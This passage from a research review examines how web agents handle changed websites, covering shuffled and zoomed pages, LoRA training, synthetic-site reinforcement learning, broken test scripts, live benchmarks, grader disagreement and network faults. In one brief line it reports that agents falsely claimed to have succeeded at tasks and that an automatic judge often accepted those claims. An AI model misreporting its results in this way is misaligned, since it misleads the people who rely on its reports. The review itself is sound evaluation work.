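B is the largest possible loss on one example, and |Θ| is the number of different models that training could produce. The first term shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The second shrinks only as the number of versions grows, so extra examples from a single version cannot reduce it.

The direction is plausible, but the bound is far too loose to predict anything about these models. A model with four billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 64 billion possible settings. With five versions, this makes the second term alone more than 60,000 times B, even though no loss can exceed B. The authors acknowledge that the constants are very large and that the bound concerns how well a model imitates its teacher, not how often it succeeds.

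Their experiment on the amount of data does not settle the matter either. Success leveled off as they added examples from one version and kept rising as they added examples from all six. But as they point out, they trained the first model only on actions and the second on full responses. A fair test would train both models on full responses from 126 runs, with one model's runs all from a single version and the other's spread over five.

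Models trained on version 6 and then on version 1 became less successful on version 6, so training on versions one after another is not a substitute for mixing them. A model trained only on a site's latest design may get worse at the previous one, which matters if some customers still see the old design.

### Training on altered screenshots

Domain randomization comes from robotics, where researchers vary the textures, lighting and colors of a simulation during training. Wang and colleagues tried the same approach on UI-TARS-1.5, one of the models they had tested on single clicks in zoomed and shuffled pages.

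They altered pages from Mind2Web's training set in the same ways and used a larger model to filter out bad examples. Three training sets had 6,500 screenshots each. One had shuffled and restyled pages, one had smaller text and zoomed-out pages, and one had all the changes. A fourth set had about 25,000 screenshots, including five restyled variants for every original. For comparison, they trained a copy on 25,000 ordinary screenshots from existing datasets.

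The team used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves a model's original weights W in place and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and d columns, then B has d rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and d columns. The rank, 8, limits how complicated the correction can be. In this experiment, the correction had 0.042% as many adjustable numbers as the full model.

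| Training | Accuracy on unchanged pages | Fall after 70% zoom | Fall after shuffling and restyling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 6,500 screenshots, all changes | 63.1% | 5.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 25,000 altered screenshots, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 25,000 altered screenshots, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 25,000 ordinary screenshots | 62.9% | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |

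The accuracy figures average direct and relational instructions, while the falls are for direct instructions only.

None of the training sets helped. Wang and colleagues describe the overall result as a decline, but "no effect" describes most of these runs better. The smallest decline, from 63.3% to 63.1%, is about three clicks out of 1,560. The clear loss came after three passes through the larger set. One pass through the same screenshots did little harm, so repetition seems to have mattered more than the number of screenshots.

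The model that made three passes also lost more accuracy on shuffled pages than the untrained model, even though most of its training pages were shuffled. The authors suggest that it learned quirks of the altered pages instead of learning to ignore the changes. Training on ordinary screenshots did not help either, which points to the training method as the main obstacle.

This is weak evidence against domain randomization in general. UI-TARS-1.5 had already trained on millions of interface elements, so a small update trained on 25,000 more screenshots may have had little chance of changing it. Low-rank adaptation also did much worse than full fine-tuning for Qwen-3 4B in Ishmam and Marino's tests. Wang and colleagues say only that the standard low-compute method fails, not that training cannot work. In Lee and colleagues' phone experiments, behavior-cloned agents did better on new home screens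 when they trained on more arrangements.

### Reinforcement learning on generated sites

Reinforcement learning can also use varied pages. If the site is laid out differently on every attempt, an agent will rarely earn a reward by clicking on a remembered position.

*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits MiniWoB++, a 2018 set of simplified web tasks, with showing the potential of reinforcement learning for operating websites. It also cites a 2020 study by Cobbe and colleagues, which found that training on computer-generated game levels helped game-playing programs cope with new levels. Training on full websites took longer to develop because someone had to build each site by hand.

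Coding models can now write the sites, but Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Weblica* that generated sites had a narrow range of styles and content unless the prompt forced them to differ. Their system therefore picks a subject, such as banking or yoga studios, from a list of 1,160 and a visual style from a list of 961. Zhang and colleagues instead give the coding model a picture of a real website and have it copy the colors, fonts, spacing and button styles.

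Kar and colleagues set aside 250 generated sites for testing. Qwen3-VL-8B, working from screenshots and clicking at coordinates, completed 56.9% of the tasks on them before training and 70.6% afterward. It could not have memorized the layouts of these sites, so it must have learned something more general. But the same system generated the training and test sites, which may share design patterns. The model also learned from 51,700 demonstrations and from recordings of real websites, so the gain does not measure the effect of varied styles alone.

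The team partly tested this by comparing training on recorded sites alone with training on generated ones. Both trained models improved on the original, and the one trained on generated sites did better on most benchmarks. The generated sites also had different tasks, such as saving changes to a profile, so their appearance may not explain the better results.

Zhang and colleagues tested more distant transfer by training UI-TARS-1.5 on generated websites and measuring its success on OSWorld's desktop tasks. Success rose from 24.5% to 27.3% after training on 200 tasks, 29.7% after 400 and 31.4% after 600. In the image editor GIMP, it rose from 51.9% to 69.2%, although no training website looked much like GIMP. Remembered positions from the training sites are therefore a poor explanation for the gain. The experiment does not show whether training on 600 tasks from a single website would have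 worked as well.

Several other projects train agents on many sites:

- *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) excludes from training any site that also appears in its test benchmarks, and reports better results on unseen sites for two small models.
- *WebHarbor* (2026) provides 153 sites and reports that a model with four billion parameters improved on unseen tasks there.
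- *WebFactory* (2026) generates layouts, steps and content together, which gives variety but makes it hard to tell which of the three a model has learned to handle.

When a familiar site changes, an agent might still follow its memory of the old version, and testing it on a new site wouldn't reveal this. To detect it, researchers would have to rearrange the training sites. Microsoft's date-picker experiment comes closer to doing this, since it kept the task the same and changed the control.

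Training on other sites may not prepare an agent for a redesign either. Ishmam and Marino trained some agents on runs from WebArena-Lite, a smaller edition of WebArena, and then on their own sites. These agents succeeded less often on version 6 than agents that skipped the WebArena-Lite training.

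## What has been observed on live, changing websites

Researchers deliberately made most of the interface changes described so far. The results matter for everyday use only if real sites change in similar ways and agents fail for similar reasons. Software testers have measured how quickly real sites change, because updates can break their test scripts. There is much less evidence on how those updates affect agents.

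### How quickly recorded scripts break

An automated browser test is a script that clicks through a site and fails if it cannot complete a step. It finds each element with a locator, such as the element's ID in the page's code, its visible text, or its position in the DOM.

For *Who's to Blame?*, a 2025 experience report, Zhang, Yao and colleagues converted tasks that people had recorded for Mind2Web in 2023 into such scripts. In late 2024, they ran the longest script for each of 120 websites on the live site, and all 120 failed. They repaired the scripts and ran them again about six months later, and 98 failed again.

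They then gave OpenAI's o3 model the failed code, the error message and a labeled screenshot, and let it propose up to five fixes for each failure.

| Cause of the second failure | Scripts | Fixed by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Small interface updates, often to element IDs | 50 | 46 |
| Fragile locators in the script | 24 | 19 |
| Steps added, removed or changed | 12 | 10 |
| Outdated test data, such as fixed dates | 5 | 5 |
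| Other | 7 | 0 |

The fixes in the table add up to 80, although the paper gives a total of 81. A fix counted as successful if the script got past the step where it had failed, so some scripts may have failed again later.

A site changes less for an agent than these numbers suggest. Many of the small updates altered or removed element IDs, which neither a screenshot nor an accessibility tree normally contains. The scripts chosen were also the longest ones, which have more steps that can break. If each step has an 89% chance of still working after six months, a 15-step script has only a 17% chance, close to the 18% that survived in this study. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Feldt and colleagues that put the typical half-life of test cases at 5 to 12 months. At that rate, 44% to 71% would survive six months.

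o3's success suggests that most of the updates left the right element recognizable to a model that could see the current page. The 12 scripts that failed because of changed steps are more relevant, since an agent that had memorized the old sequence would have failed there too.

### Tasks that expire

A site can change so much that a task becomes impossible. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) rechecked 780 Mind2Web tasks on live sites a year after the dataset's release and found that 96 of them (12%) had expired, even though they had already left out tasks tied to particular dates. Mind2Web-Live, the 542-task benchmark they built from the remaining tasks, needed 18 repairs in its first three months.

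Xue, Qi and colleagues sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks and judged 47% of them invalid or outdated (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025). That figure is high partly because it includes tasks whose recorded route no longer worked, even if an agent could still reach the goal another way.

Teams that run live benchmarks usually replace broken tasks. Xue and colleagues promise to replace them with tasks of similar difficulty. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) introduces a live benchmark called KNOWS, whose team has committed to checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals and archiving every earlier version. Replacing broken tasks keeps comparisons between agents fair, but it removes some of the cases in which a site changed most. A steady score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that an agent copes with redesigns.

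### Scores on live sites

By early 2025, several developers had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Xue and colleagues suspected these scores were too high and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. People judged every run. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 56.3%. The other four agents completed between 28% and 31%.

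It would be easy to read this drop as the cost of moving from fixed pages to changing ones, but both benchmarks use live sites. The tasks and the grading explain much of it:

- A simple agent that ran one Google search and opened a result solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web.
- WebVoyager's automatic judge, using GPT-4o, agreed with people only 74% of the time on average. It often accepted an agent's false claim of success.

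Developers may also have tuned their agents to WebVoyager's 15 sites, which could include learning their layouts, but nobody tested this.

The errors on Online-Mind2Web are not clearly caused by layout either. Xue and colleagues attribute 57.7% of Operator's failures to wrong or missing filters and sorting, and 19.6% to navigation. Operator often ignored a price range or a date in the request. An agent could miss a filter because the filter had moved, but the classification does not record where the agent looked.

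Later scores are hard to compare with these. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 42.3% for GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness, which is the best of 22 evaluations on Online-Mind2Web but well below Operator's score, even though GPT-5 is newer. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of the tasks in one harness and 36.7% in another, but with only 300 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

Practice on synthetic websites can help agents on live ones. In *Back to Basics* (October 2026), Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on short exercises on synthetic sites, such as setting a filter or dragging an item. They combined it with an untrained copy that plans the task, and success rose by 16.1 points on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 points on WebVoyager. Positions memorized on the synthetic sites would have been of little use on the live sites. Some of the gain may come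 from the planner, because the short exercises did not directly improve the trained model's success on full tasks.

### Copies and live sites compared

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks on simulated sites, includes a comparison with 70 similar tasks on real sites. GPT-5 completed 48.3% of the simulated tasks and 31.4% of the real ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 36.8% and 24.3%. GPT-4o did slightly better on the real sites (5.7%, compared with 3.4%). The two sets contain different tasks, and many of the real sites blocked agents, so the drops cannot be attributed to unfamiliar layouts.

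Pan and colleagues ran the same 40 tasks on stored pages and on live sites. One of the models they tested, MindAct, had been trained on Mind2Web's stored pages, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were general-purpose models.

| Model | Correct steps, stored pages | Tasks completed, stored pages | Checkpoints reached, live | Tasks completed, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 7.5% |
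| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 2.5% | 35.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 5.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% |

MindAct led on the stored pages and came last on the live sites. Memorization of old pages could explain this, but so could the change in scoring. The stored-page test gives credit for matching recorded actions, which favors a model trained on such recordings, while the live test accepts any route to the checkpoints. MindAct also completed only one fewer live task than each of the other two models, with three of 40 compared to four.

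### A frozen agent over one week

The best way to measure how a changing site affects an agent would be to run the same unchanged agent on it repeatedly. An early experiment in *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) did this for a few days. The paper used reinforcement learning to train a 1.3-billion-parameter phone agent on tasks such as searching for a product on newegg.com and selecting the first result. The agent sees the last two screenshots and taps at coordinates, so it could have memorized positions.

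Bai and colleagues trained their agent on runs from June 1 to 3. From June 7 to 11, they compared a frozen copy with one that kept learning from new runs. The frozen copy's performance gradually declined, while the other's held steady. They attribute the decline to changes in websites and apps, but they did not identify those changes, and the paper's text includes no numbers for the decline.

A week is probably too short for redesigns to have had much effect. If sites kept changing at the rate that broke the repaired test scripts, only about 7% of those long scripts would fail within eight days. Bai and colleagues mention things that change faster, such as pop-up advertisements, login requests, temporary blocks and the order of search results. Running the frozen copy again on stored pages from early June would have helped to rule out chance, because an equal decline on those pages could not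 have been caused by changes to the sites.

No team appears to have published repeated runs of an unchanged agent on the same live sites over several months. The nearest equivalent, *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), is a study of automated browsing that measured access rather than task success. When it revisited a set of sites after three months, the share of landing pages that refused access had risen by 3.8 percentage points. Such refusals could lower an agent's success rate by a similar amount even if the sites' layouts had not changed.

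### Graders and network faults

Switching graders can change an agent's score on live websites even if the agent and the sites stay the same. When people judged Operator's runs on Online-Mind2Web, its success rate was 61.3%. For the same runs, Xue and colleagues' automatic judge gave 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. *WebForge* (2026) cites another test in which GPT-4o agreed with people 68% of the time. If a team upgraded its judge between tests, the change in score could look like the effect of a site redesign.

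Poor connections can lower an agent's success rate even more. *WAREX* adds faults to existing benchmarks without changing the sites themselves. It routes the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program that can delay or replace pages before they reach the agent. To simulate a network error, the proxy waits and then returns an error page. To simulate a server error, it returns the kind of message a site sends during a temporary problem. The table shows GPT-4o's success rates, including runs in which its prompt included an instruction to refresh the page after an error.

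| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On WebVoyager, network errors eliminated almost all of the agent's successes, and adding one instruction restored them. The agent evidently could do the tasks but did not try reloading the page. On WebArena, it often gave up early, averaging 3.2 steps after a network error compared with 12.6 without one. The instruction did not help with network errors on REAL. For server errors on WebVoyager, the paper's text reports a gain of only 0.25%, but its table shows a gain of 11 points.

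Some faults can look like a redesign. When the proxy delayed a page's JavaScript, some images and buttons appeared broken or missing. A researcher who saw only the failed clicks might wrongly conclude that the agent had looked for a button in its old place, when the button had not loaded yet.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may recover better. Training can also help. The 2026 version of *WAREX* trained Qwen3-8B on runs that recovered from failures, which raised the model's error recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. The GPT-4o results still fit those from RealGUINoise, where delays and interruptions lowered success more than visual changes did.

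### Replaying earlier versions of real sites

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by hosting several real versions of a site themselves, with the same data, network and grader for each. *WebEvolve* (Ge, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a progress report from March, describes an unfinished project of this kind. The team tested Qwen3-VL-8B on four versions each of Linkding (a bookmark manager), a small encyclopedia, and mock copies of Amazon and TikTok.

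| Site | Oldest version | Second | Third | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linkding | 81.8% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Amazon copy | 50.0% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| SimpleWiki | 78.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TikTok copy | 70.0% | 100% | 94.0% | 100% |

Linkding's success rates differ by one task out of 22. Judging by the percentages, Amazon had only eight tasks per version, so the drop from 75% to 50% is two tasks. SimpleWiki shows a clearer difference, with eight failures out of 38 on the oldest version and none on the others. Ge and colleagues attribute these failures to that version's older page addresses and navigation.

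A larger test on the Amazon copy, with about 300 tasks, separated the types of change. All 11 failures came from changes to the workflow, and moving buttons caused none. This suggests that position matters less than the order of steps, but the test may have been too easy for the model. The project's software can find elements through the page's code, in which case a button's position on the screen hardly matters. That software also caused some of the failures on the TikTok copy, where the search button was visible but the click command could not find it in the code. One of the 11 Amazon failures was a grading error, because the agent reached the shopping cart but the checker required the word "basket" in the page's address.

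Another approach is to replay recorded pages. In *WARC-Bench*, Srivastava et al. (2026) test agents on short tasks using web archives of real pages. Their best trained open model completed 52.8% of the tasks. A team could archive the same pages in March and September and run one agent on both versions, although the benchmark was not designed for this comparison. This would work best for short tasks, which are less likely to need a page missing from the archive.

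Existing archives may not be complete enough for older sites. Ishmam and Marino used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to recreate old designs for *TIMEWARP*, but they could not rely on it entirely because its coverage had gaps.

A company redesigning its own site could run a simpler test by sending the same agent to the old and new versions on the same day, with the same products and login. It could then record whether the agent's wrong clicks on the new version land where the buttons used to be.

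### Models without perturbation results

None of the perturbation studies covers the newest flagship models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon). RealGUINoise tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and LoWAgent tested GPT-6 Luna, though only in different languages. *StressWeb* did move elements, but the newest model it tested was Claude Opus 4.5.

The gap is wider for the tests that come closest to isolating position. GUI-Perturbed tested only small models, and the phone study that moved only the icons used GPT-4o. A current flagship model may read a rearranged page much better than these models, but it may also have been trained far more on copies of popular sites.
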